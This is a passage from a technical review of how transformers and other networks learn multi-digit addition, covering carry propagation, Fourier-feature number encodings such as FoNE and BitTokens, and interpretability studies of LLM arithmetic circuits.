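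The difference was much smaller in models already trained on text. This may be because a rotation doesn't need a separate rule for each pair, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found number circles in a pre-trained Pythia model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They think Pythia's text training, which used multi-digit tokens, weakened the advantage of base 10.

How far carries travel also affects how much training data a network needs. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. In bases 6, 12 and 24, the carry from a digit never depends on the carry it receives. To reach 90% accuracy, the networks needed about 400 different training numbers in base 6, 1,700 in base 12 and 2,000 in base 24. They needed about 6,000 in base 8,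 where carries can travel further, even though base 8 uses fewer distinct digits than base 12. The advantage of base 6 wouldn't apply to ordinary addition, where a column can pass on a carry it receives in any base.

None of the three token sizes worked well on operands longer than 10 digits. A fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters got all 5,000 test problems wrong when one operand had 11 to 15 digits and the other had 1 to 5. The only clear success was in base 1,000, where a fine-tuned model got 90% right when one operand had 11 digits and the other had 1 to 8. An 11-digit number takes four tokens in base 1,000, just like a 10-digit number, so the model didn't have to handle a new token count. Accuracy quickly dropped to zero once an operand needed a fifth token.

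A base-10 model answered 83,186,863,480 + 3 with 8,318,686,351, which ignores the last digit of the first number and adds 3 to the rest. A base-1,000 model answered 2,929,747,175,022 + 9 with 2,929,747,184. Both errors misalign the operands by one token, like the errors that Bie and colleagues found in much larger models.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has more trouble beyond the training range in bases 100 and 1,000 because it has to distinguish more tokens and learn more operations on them. Their evidence is thin. In one base-10 example, the model included a carry from the digit it otherwise ignored, while in similar examples in bases 100 and 1,000 it didn't. All of these answers were wrong, and measured in digits, the model got further in base 1,000 than in base 10.

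### A rule that works in every column

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, reports much greater generalization with a network that isn't a transformer. It represents a binary sum as a row of cells. All cells use the same learned rule to update their states from their neighbours, and round the result to an exact symbol after every update. The network has 99 parameters and trained on 16-bit numbers for about 24 seconds. Wei reports 100% accuracy on numbers of up to a million bits.

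The number of updates depends on how far the carries travel. A random sum of million-bit numbers took 22 updates. Adding 1 to a million-bit number made only of ones took 1,000,001 updates, because the carry had to cross every column.

The accuracy is plausible, but it is weak evidence on whether a network can discover addition. Wei trained the rule on the correct result of every update, so the network never had to work out the rule from finished sums. Each binary column adds two bits and a carry, which gives only eight cases. Once the rule is right for all eight, sharing it between columns and rounding after each update guarantee the correct answer at any length. The million-bit test therefore mainly confirms that the design works as intended.

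Wei also claims that transformers fail because attention connects distant positions directly, and that better position schemes extend their range by a factor of only two or three. Wei trained no transformer for comparison. The second claim is wrong, since *Position Coupling* reports a factor of 6.67 and Abacus embeddings reached at least five.

The design shows that a length-independent procedure needs one rule for all columns and an exact state to pass between them. Kruthoff compares the circuit in two-layer transformers to a full adder, the electronic component that takes two bits and an incoming carry and produces a bit and an outgoing carry. A transformer that writes reversed answers could apply such a rule once for every token it writes. But it would have to use the same rule in every column, and ordinary training doesn't force it to.

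### Do the successful networks use the Clock?

No published study appears to have looked for Fourier features of numbers in a transformer that can add much longer numbers than it trained on. The closest is *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, which applies a Fourier transform to the vectors for token positions, not numbers. The network in that study failed outside its training lengths. Zhou and colleagues found Fourier features in a GPT-2-XL model, but it added only numbers that fit in one token.

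Most of the available evidence is about how successful networks find the right digits. Cho and colleagues confirmed that their trained networks attend to a constant number of tokens at each step. Cai and colleagues found that length transfer goes along with reuse of the same attention heads for both tasks. *Position Coupling* proves that one layer with two attention heads can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of the network's vectors, but the proof uses a network designed by hand, and training may produce a different one.

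Quirke and colleagues' carry circuits are better understood, but they come from networks built for fixed lengths. In networks for 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits, the network first records whether each column creates a carry by itself. It computes the effect of a longer carry chain only when it outputs the answer. That result appears two tokens late in networks for 5 or 6 digits and three tokens late in those for 8 digits. With 10 to 13 digits, the activations for "carry" and "no carry" are also closer together. Even with a separate network for each length, longer sums seem to make the carry harder to represent.

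We can't tell from accuracy on long sums whether a network uses circles. The position labels let it handle the extra length, and within a column, a period-10 circle would work as well as a table of the 200 possible combinations of two digits and a carry.

Finding a digit's residue with a probe wouldn't settle the question either. In the Collatz experiments, Gomezjurado Gonzalez could read a number's low-order residues as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one, because the last few input digits already contain them. A more convincing test would rotate the circular representation of one operand digit by 36° in a column beyond the training length. If the network adds by rotation, the answer digit should increase by one, and a change from 9 to 0 should also send a carry to the next column.

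## Do number encodings built from Fourier features remove the limit?

They replace it with a limit that the designer chooses, which can be very high at little cost. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, wrote the circles directly into a model's input instead of relying on training to produce them. FoNE, short for Fourier Number Embedding, replaces every number in a text with one special token and adds a circle to that token's vector for each decimal place:

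FoNE(x) = [cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)] for T = 10, 100, …, 10ᵐ

Here m is the number of digits before the decimal point. Digits after the point get circles with periods 1, 0.1 and so on. Each digit therefore takes up two dimensions.

### One circle for each power of ten

With m = 4, FoNE encodes 4,738 with the angles in the third column:

| Period | Remainder of 4,738 | Angle in the input | Digit at that place | Angle required in the output |
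| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 288° | 8 | 288° |
| 100 | 38 | 136.8° | 3 | 108° |
| 1,000 | 738 | 265.68° | 7 | 252° |
| 10,000 | 4,738 | 170.568° | 4 | 144° |

The number 14,738 leaves the same four remainders as 4,738 and gets the same encoding, so this version covers only 0 to 9,999. The sum 4,738 + 6,512 = 11,250 would come out as 1,250 unless the designer added a fifth circle.

The method of Zhou and colleagues still has a range limit, because m is fixed before training. Their description of it as "eliminating range limitations" is fair only as a comparison with earlier number embeddings, which they say can usually represent fewer than five digits accurately. But m is easy to raise, since each extra circle multiplies the range by ten without bringing any numbers closer together, and a vector with 4,096 dimensions, like GPT-J's, has room for 2,048 circles. The remainders are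 also readable by design, unlike in the LSTM of Fu and colleagues, because nothing else about the number varies along the same coordinates.

To read a digit of the output, FoNE takes one pair of coordinates from the last layer, compares it with the ten points for 0 to 9 on a period-10 circle, and picks the best match. The last column of the table shows the angles this readout needs. They differ from the input angles because each input angle also depends on all the lower digits. If the network passed on the input encoding of 4,738 unchanged, the readout would turn the tens angle of 136.8° into a 4 and the thousands angle of 170.568° into a 5, giving 5,748.

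So even a network that rotated every circle perfectly would still have to remove the lower digits' contribution to the angles, which brings back part of the carry problem. On the period-10,000 circle, 3,999 and 4,000 are 0.036° apart, but their thousands digits must be 36° apart in the output. The circles with shorter periods contain the information needed to tell the two numbers apart, but the network has to learn to use it.

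### Addition within the designed range

Zhou and colleagues trained models of several sizes from random weights, using the Llama-3.2-1B architecture. In their main comparison, the models added six-digit numbers with three digits after the decimal point. The baseline encodings were one token per digit, Llama's own tokens, and xVal, which scales a single vector by the number's value. They also fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama model on the same problems.

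With FoNE, a model with about 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy after training on 6,400 problems. Models using the two ordinary ways of splitting numbers into tokens needed 409,600, 64 times as many. With 3,200 problems, FoNE did better than the fine-tuned Llama model, and with 51,200 it made no errors on the test set. Zhou and colleagues also report that only FoNE got every answer right on more than 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication.

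Memorization can't explain this, because 6,400 examples are only about one in 80 million of the roughly 500 billion different pairs of six-digit numbers. The network must have learned something that works across the whole range. FoNE also removes one of the main sources of error in long sums, the search for the matching digit in the other operand, because a digit's place determines its coordinates.

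A perfect score on random problems is weaker evidence about long carry chains, because only about one in 220,000 six-digit sums has a carry that runs from the units through the other five columns.

In these addition experiments, the test problems came from the same pool as the training problems, with operands of up to six digits. The results show excellent generalization to new numbers of familiar length, but the experiments didn't test longer numbers.

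Adding spare circles in advance wouldn't automatically make longer numbers work. Suppose a model has ten circles but trains only on whole numbers below 1,000,000. Its training operands all lie within 0.036° of zero on the largest circle and within 3.6° on the circle with period 100,000,000. An eight-digit operand would land at angles absent from training. The eighth digit of every training answer would also be 0, so the network would learn to output 0 there, much as Shintani's networks learned to predict a 0 or 1 in the hundreds place.

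Each decimal place also has its own coordinates, so a rule learned for the thousands place doesn't automatically apply to the ten-millions place. Methods such as Abacus embeddings make this transfer easier because they use the same ten digit tokens in every column.

### Using a line instead of circles

*xVal* (2023) encodes a number by multiplying one learned vector by the number's value, so numbers lie along a straight line instead of on circles and never wrap around. A separate output head outputs the predicted value. The model's output changes smoothly with its input, which suits the scientific data xVal was designed for, where a close answer is often good enough.

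Precision is a problem for xVal. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length, which would erase a value stored as length, so xVal first squeezes all numbers into the interval from −5 to 5. If that interval has to hold the whole numbers from −999,999 to 999,999, neighbours are 0.000005 apart. FoNE avoids this problem because rescaling a vector doesn't change the angles on its circles.

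A model can also combine periodic features with a term that grows with the number, as the helix in GPT-J does. The encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses circles with periods from 0.001 to 1 trillion and adds a term computed from the logarithm of the number's size. One trillion and 2 trillion share a point on every circle, but their base-10 logarithms differ by 0.30, which should be enough to separate them. The difference shrinks to 0.04 between 10 and 11 trillion and to 0.004 between 100 and 101 trillion. The extra term therefore extends the range only until the difference is too small for the network to resolve.

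### BitTokens and a less favourable test of FoNE

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) wanted models to calculate without long written reasoning. In their tests, GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions exactly right when it wrote an average of 3,779 tokens per problem, but 76.6% when it wrote about 21. They couldn't rule out that such commercial models used a hidden calculator.

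Kreitner and colleagues' own encoding, BitTokens, stores a number in the 64-bit format that computers normally use for decimal numbers. One bit gives the sign, 11 give the scale as a power of two, and 52 give the digits in binary. Each bit becomes one coordinate, and they append the bits of the reciprocal to help with division. The format covers sizes up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ with 15 to 17 significant digits.

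BitTokens also have a finite range, but they fail differently from FoNE at large numbers. With 17 circles for whole-number digits, FoNE gives 10¹⁷ + 1 the same encoding as 1. BitTokens round 10¹⁷ + 1 to 10¹⁷, which is wrong only in the last digit.

Kreitner and colleagues also proved that circles suit addition, because multiplying the operands' encodings circle by circle, as in the Clock, gives the encoding of the sum. They list nine requirements for a good number encoding and find that FoNE meets all but the last, which is that all basic operations have learnable algorithms. Multiplication has no comparable shortcut, so a network would have to decode the circles into digits, multiply those and encode the result again.

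They then trained transformers with 117 million parameters on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ in size. These are the results for addition and subtraction, which they counted as one task:

| Encoding | Exact answers after training on several tasks | Score after training on this task alone | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token per digit | 96.2% | 1.000 | 49.0 |
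| Up to three digits per token | 92.6% | 0.999 | 31.2 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 0.998 | 7.9 |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 0.851 | 8.3 |
| xVal | 0.2% | 0.090 | 8.3 |

The score is roughly the share of the 15 significant digits that are correct before the first error, so FoNE's 0.851 corresponds to almost 13 correct digits.

FoNE's result is surprisingly poor for an encoding that is supposed to make addition simple, but the test was much harder than the one in the original paper. The encoding used 17 circles for whole-number digits and 32 for decimals, and the network had to produce all the digits in one step. FoNE also encodes only a number's size and leaves the minus sign to a separate token. In half of these problems, the signs and the operator require the model to subtract one size from the other. The model must then determine which is larger to get the sign right, and circles represent this poorly.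 FoNE's weak results on sorting lists of numbers (57.4% correct in the multi-task training, compared with 99.8% for BitTokens) fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it separately from the other possible causes.

The test was also unfair to xVal. Kreitner and colleagues rescaled the numbers logarithmically to fit such a wide range into the interval from −5 to 5. After this rescaling, adding two numbers no longer corresponds to adding their positions on the line, which removes xVal's main advantage for this task.

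BitTokens clearly beat FoNE here, but their lead over ordinary digits is small and depends on the training. Kreitner and colleagues normally introduced the hardest tasks, such as multiplication, gradually. Without that schedule, BitTokens scored 0.948 on addition, compared with 0.967 for single digits and 0.813 for FoNE. A base-10 version of BitTokens scored 0.937 with the schedule, so using binary explains only part of the gap to FoNE. Ni points out that BitTokens need a special vocabulary and output head, and that the model has to learn bitwise logic instead of decimal arithmetic. The clearest benefit of BitTokens for addition is that they match the scores of ordinary tokens while using about a sixth as many tokens as single digits.

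*GeoNum* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compared several encodings in Llama 3.2 models, including the GeoNum encoding, which is limited to five digits before the decimal point. On decimal addition, the 3-billion-parameter model with FoNE came within 5% of the right answer in 99% of cases, but within 0.1% in only 32%. The figures were 97% and 25% with xVal, and 98% and 52% with GeoNum.

Jin and colleagues also used a set of altered arithmetic problems to test generalization beyond the training distribution. The same model came within 5% of the right answer 38% of the time with FoNE, 45% with xVal and 74% with GeoNum. Ordinary fine-tuning without a special encoding did best, at 82%. All values in these tests were below 100,000, so they don't show how FoNE handles longer numbers. But FoNE's poor result suggests that building the circles into the encoding doesn't make a model robust to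 other changes in the problems.

### Networks with sine neurons

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, put the periodicity in the neurons instead of the input. Their networks add m terms, each between 0 and p − 1, modulo p. Each neuron applies a sine to the weighted sum of its inputs, whereas most networks use a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

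Two sine neurons are enough for any number of terms, provided that each neuron can add a constant, or bias, before it takes the sine. One way to build such a network is to give each term s the weight 2πs/p. The weighted sum is then

θ = 2π(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)/p

One neuron outputs sin θ, and the other adds a quarter turn to θ first, so it outputs cos θ. The output layer then scores each candidate c by cos(θ − 2πc/p), as in the last step of the Clock. For 7 + 8 + 9 modulo 10, the angles 252°, 288° and 324° add up to 864°, which is two full turns plus 144°, the angle for 4. Because the network adds the angles as plain numbers before converting the sum to a point on a circle, it doesn't need the products that make the Clock hard to implement.

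Without a bias, Huang and Li's construction for all lengths needs about p/2 neurons and solves at least 1 − 1/p of problems if p is odd, or 1 − 2/p if p is even. ReLU networks without a bias do much worse. They need at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons, which is 83 for a thousand terms modulo 10, and no single network can be correct at two lengths that have different remainders modulo p.

The second result holds because scaling the input of a ReLU network without a bias scales all its scores equally. The input only counts how often each number occurs, so the input for four ones is 4/3 times the input for three ones. The network therefore picks the same answer for both, although the right answers are 3 and 4. This argument fails if the network has a bias, but the underlying problem remains. As the count grows, the scores of a fixed ReLU network eventually change linearly, while the right answer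 keeps cycling.

In Huang and Li's experiments, trained sine networks stayed almost perfectly accurate far beyond the number of terms they had trained on, while ReLU networks fell to chance accuracy. This is length generalization, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, and the paper's bounds on how much training data a network needs apply to new problems of the same length. The learned weights also have to be very precise. If each term's angle were too large by 0.1°, the error would reach 18° after 180 terms, which is half a step on a circle with ten points.

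The result also depends on conditions that ordinary addition doesn't meet. The modulus never changes, every possible term can appear in training, and the order of the terms doesn't matter, so the network has nothing to align. Adding more terms only moves the sum further around the same circle, and the number of full turns doesn't affect the answer.

Longer numbers, however, need additional digit places, either as more tokens or as more circles, and the full turns become part of the answer. In 7 + 8 + 9 = 24, the sine network finds the 4 but discards the two turns, which are the carry into the tens. A sine network could therefore find the units digit of a sum with a thousand operands, a task Gemma-7B already struggled with at four. To find the tens digit, the sine network would need a second circle of period 100 or some way to count the turns, and each further place would require a similar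 addition.

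## How can one tell a general addition procedure from heuristics?

Accuracy can't settle the question alone, because a large enough collection of special rules can get every sum in a bounded range right. A general procedure should differ from such a collection in four ways:

- It gives the right answer at any length, provided it can take enough steps.
- It applies one rule at every decimal place, not a separate rule for each.
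- It works whatever symbols stand for the digits.
- Its errors come from noise, so they are spread over all problems of similar difficulty. A collection of rules instead fails on the cases it doesn't cover.

Pencil-and-paper addition meets all four criteria, but a system can fail two of them and still contain a sound addition procedure. A pocket calculator, for example, handles only a limited number of digits and can't accept letters as input.

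### What a single pass allows

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it generates. If the whole answer has to be one token, the model cannot meet the first criterion. Llama 3 has number tokens only up to 999, so a single pass can at most give correct answers throughout that range.

Over many passes, fixed depth doesn't have to be a limit, since a model that writes the units digit first has the same small job at every step. Even a model that writes the leading digit first doesn't need one layer per column to find the carry, because attention can look at all columns at once. An attention head could pick out the nearest lower column whose sum isn't 9, which decides the carry, by giving each lower column the score

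score = −2d − 50s

where d is the distance in columns, and s is 1 if the column sums to 9 and 0 otherwise. Attention weights are proportional to e^score, so the right column gets most of the weight as long as fewer than about 25 nines lie in between. After that, the carry signal shrinks about sevenfold with every further nine. Larger constants would extend the range, but in this design some chain is always too long for the network's numerical precision.

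The second criterion depends on how numbers are split into tokens. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, so with one token per digit, the same neurons can add every column. When one token holds three digits, the units, tens and hundreds are different directions in one vector, and neurons that read one of them don't automatically work for the others. A single forward pass could also handle new symbols if the early layers replaced each symbol's vector with that of the digit it stands for. The fourth criterion applies equally to a single pass and a long written calculation.

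### Longer numbers and swapped operands

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, turned similar criteria into three tests. To pass, a model's accuracy must never rise as numbers get longer, it must give the same answer for A + B and B + A, and its performance must hold up when other symbols replace the digits. They tested models from families such as Llama, Qwen, GPT, Claude and Gemini on sums of numbers below 2⁶⁴ (up to 20 digits). Their prompts asked for written steps, so the results don't show what these models can do in a single pass.

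On the first test, they report that many models got worse at 4 to 6 digits and then recovered at 8 to 10. Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B look more like a plateau. Accuracy was 99.0% with 3 digits, 89.3% with 6, 79.2% with 9, 79.0% with 13 and 57.7% with 20. The test is also too strict, because a model could fail it even if it applied one general rule to every pair of tokens. For example, GPT-5 would fail because its accuracy rises and falls with a period of three digits, which is due to how its tokenizer splits numbers.

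For the second test, they counted how many of 50,000 pairs a model got right in one order but wrong in the other. A model whose mistakes in the two orders have nothing to do with each other would do this in p(1 − p) of all pairs, where p is its accuracy. The table compares this with the counts at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always writes its top-scoring token:

| Model | Accuracy | Pairs right only as A + B | Expected from unrelated mistakes |
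| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 11,918 | 11,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 13,324 | 12,300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 7,442 | 7,100 |

The comparison is rough because it treats all sums as equally hard. Still, the violations are about as common as expected from any model that makes this many mistakes, so they are weak evidence about whether the mistakes come from a noisy procedure or from gaps between rules.

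A stricter version of the test used ten random samples for each problem and counted only violations that appeared in all ten. Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 such violations and Llama 3.1 8B had 6. Randomness in sampling can't easily explain the larger number, but an internal error that depends on the exact prompt could, because it would repeat in every sample.

### New symbols

In the third test, which produced the most striking results, Yan and colleagues replaced the ten digits with letters, so that 1996 + 126 became "dcce + dae". The prompt included the complete addition table for the letters, instructions for adding column by column, and two worked examples.

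| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental, with reasoning) | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 0.6% |

The abstract gives accuracy with symbols as 7.5% or less, which is wrong for most of the models in this table. All the models date from early 2025 or before. But accuracy drops by a large amount for every model, and Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching familiar patterns and have not learned the rule.

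The obvious objection is that a model may have a procedure for adding digits but be unable to feed it letters. It would have to look up every letter in the prompt, and a tokenizer can merge neighbouring letters into one token, as it does in ordinary words. Small errors in this step add up quickly. In one set of results for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy with letters fell with length almost exactly as it would if the model had a 75% chance of getting each column right (the last column uses the middle length of each group):

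| Digits | Accuracy with letters | 75% chance per column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 56% |
| 4–6 | 24.3% | 24% |
| 7–9 | 9.4% | 10% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

By the fourth criterion, this looks like a general procedure carried out badly. But another table in the same paper reports 29.1% for the same model on 1 to 3 digits and 0.07% on 4 to 6, so the match with the criterion is only suggestive.

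In another experiment, ordinary digits stood for other digits, such as 1 for 0. Accuracy on the shortest sums was 1.3%, compared with 55.4% with letters. Digits are familiar symbols, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole problem. Their usual meanings probably interfere with the new ones.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on letters is a better test of the objection. The model then got 96.9% of the sums with 1 to 3 digits right, which suggests that its earlier failures on short sums were mostly due to the unfamiliar input. But its accuracy fell to 69.4% with 4 to 6 digits, 23.1% with 7 to 9 and 1.2% with 10 to 12. Before this training, it got 79.0% of sums with 10 to 12 ordinary digits right, so if it had learned to translate letters into digits and then added as before, it should have done much better on the longer sums. The same training reduced its accuracy on ordinary digits to zero, though, so it may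 have damaged the original procedure or taught the model to answer everything in letters.

### Rules in single neurons

Behavioural tests can't identify a mechanism, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked inside the models and call what they found an algorithm, but they allow that the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied many of the same models but concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics". Their study covered GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with operands from 0 to 300.

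In Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 MLP neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for the later layers to produce the right answers. They plotted each neuron's activation against both operands and looked for recognizable patterns:

| Type of rule | Example of when the neuron is active |
| --- | --- |
| Range | the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | the first operand is even |
| Digit pattern | an operand has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
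| Identical operands | both operands are the same |

Division had a further type, for neurons that promote a few unrelated results. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule applied to at least 60% of the problems that activated it most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. For 226 − 68, some neurons raise the scores of all results in the right range, and others raise the scores of results with the right digits. No single neuron produces the answer, but 158 gets the highest total score.

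They tested this account by switching off all the neurons of one type. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it did on other problems. They also selected neurons whose rules fit each particular problem, and switching off a few of these in each layer made the model fail on most problems. The rules therefore identify neurons that matter for a given sum.

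The error analysis fits less well with the idea that failures come from missing cases. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. A bag of heuristics can therefore fail because this combined support is too weak. Such errors look much like noise, so the fourth criterion is less useful than it first appears.

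The same work suggests why swapping the operands can change an answer. In Llama 3 8B, one attention head copies the first operand to the last token and another copies the second. Each order can therefore introduce different errors as the numbers are copied, even if the later layers treat them identically.

On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues go further and call a separate, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely. They point to Pythia-6.9B, where these neurons already accounted for most of the arithmetic at the earliest training checkpoint that performed well. This rules out a separate mechanism that works without these neurons, but the neurons could still be parts of an algorithm themselves.

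Deng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that models learning multiplication start with shortcuts that need only a few input tokens and later learn more complicated ones. Placing numbers on circles offers no simple way to multiply them, so a model could use such shortcuts for multiplication and still add by rotation.

### Rough size and last digit

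Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a third arrangement. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum and another finds its last digit. The second path contains a unit that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), uses the same example to distinguish units that detect properties of the operands, units that act like entries in a lookup table, and units that represent properties of the sum, such as "about 92".

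The two paths are enough to identify the answer, even if the estimate is fairly inaccurate, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is less than 5 away from 92. If the estimate were as precise as GPT-J's number line, it would be close enough about 98% of the time when adding two numbers below 100. With the same relative precision, it would be close enough only 18% of the time for numbers up to 999. Three-digit sums would then need at least one more path to supply the tens digit.

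These results come from a substitute for the real network. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then traces how that component's units influence one another. These units may divide the work differently from the original neurons. A unit for "6 plus 9" is evidence that the model uses the last digits, but it doesn't show that the original network has a table with one entry for each pair.

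### Can a neuron fit both descriptions?

A neuron with a periodic input can act as a heuristic for remainders or digit patterns if it is active only when that input exceeds a threshold. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted cosines to the inputs of GPT-J's neurons, while Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons' activations after the nonlinear function. If a neuron's input is cos(2π(n − 8)/10), where n is the sum, and the neuron is active only above 0.9, it responds to exactly the sums that end in 8. With a period of 2 instead of 10, such a neuron responds to even or odd sums.

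Ranges are harder to explain this way. A neuron with period 100, centred on 165 and active above a threshold of 0.59, responds to sums from about 150 to 180, but also to sums from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. To respond to only one range, it needs a slower wave or a contribution from the linear part of the helix. Range neurons are therefore the best place to look for a mechanism other than the Clock, especially if their range doesn't repeat every hundred.

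Feucht and colleagues show how rules and rotation can coexist in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's gated neurons multiply two readings of their input. One of the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 has a period of 5. In questions about the time of day, one of its readings responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. By itself, this neuron acts as a rule for cases like "six hours after 15:00". But the outputs of all the period-5 neurons add up to a vector that points at the angle of the sum modulo 5.

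This works because of the identity

cos A · cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B)

A neuron that multiplies a cosine of each operand produces a term for their sum, which the Clock uses, and an unwanted term for their difference. With suitable phases, the difference terms from several neurons cancel and the sum terms add up. In the questions about cycles, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the two inputs separately. In plain addition, all of them respond to a mixture of both operands in each reading, so the actual computation follows the identity less closely.

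These 28 neurons can't be a lookup table with one neuron for each pair of last digits, because such a table would need 100 neurons, or 55 if order didn't matter, and these 28 cover six different periods. Switching off the 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off everything else in the layer's MLP left it at 86%. Neurons in other layers may still store individual cases, which would be consistent with Kantamneni and Tegmark's suggestion of an ensemble.

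One could test for coordination by switching off a single neuron. If the neuron stores a table entry, this should affect only one pair of digits, but if it contributes to a rotation, the results for many pairs should shift slightly. Feucht and colleagues did something similar when they switched off the two neurons of period 2. The model then gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer, which have the wrong parity. These neurons evidently help the model distinguish the right answer from adjacent numbers in many different sums.

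### The same adder for months, but not for larger numbers

Llama-3.1-8B uses its adder for hours, months and weekdays, and Feucht and colleagues steered all three kinds of answer with Fourier probes trained only on ordinary sums. To change the answer to "four months after March" from July to June, they rotated the model's representation on each of the probes' circles from the angle for 7 to the angle for 6.

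They also copied activations between tasks. When they copied the part that represents the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Copying the activation for 6 + 8 into a month problem could make it answer February. Even when the model gave a wrong month, copying the activation into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. Some of its mistakes therefore come from converting a sum such as 14 or 30 back into a month, not from the addition.

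This is good evidence for reuse across symbols. The model can use August as an 8 in the same circuit that adds numerals, but the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B got only 0.6% of sums right when arbitrary letters stood for digits. Llama must have learned from a great deal of text that August is the eighth month, whereas it could learn which letter meant 8 only from the prompt. The contrast supports the objection that a model can fail with new symbols because of errors in converting them to numbers rather than in adding.

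Reusing a procedure across tasks is different from reusing it across magnitudes. With the offsets in the experiments, the sums never exceed 36 for months, 21 for weekdays and about 72 for hours. These sums all fit on the circles the model already uses for two-digit numbers, so a new task only requires a new way to map inputs onto the circles and read answers off them. Larger numbers may need longer periods, more chunks or a carry between chunks, none of which is needed for questions about months.

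Two results also hint at a limit. Copying the result of a months question into an addition problem raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and 114 sometimes became the more probable of the two. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds place for months. When only the 28 neurons remained active in their layer, most of the additional errors involved two large operands. The researchers suspect that they missed neurons with longer periods. Neurons for different periods write in perpendicular directions, so those that turn the period-10 circle wouldn't also turn a period-1,000 circle.

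The adder could also be reused for numbers with several tokens, because the same neurons run at every token position. In a six-digit sum, they could add the upper pair of chunks first and then the lower pair. One could test this by using probes trained on sums below 100 to turn the circles for the upper chunk by one step, then checking whether the answer increases by exactly 1,000.
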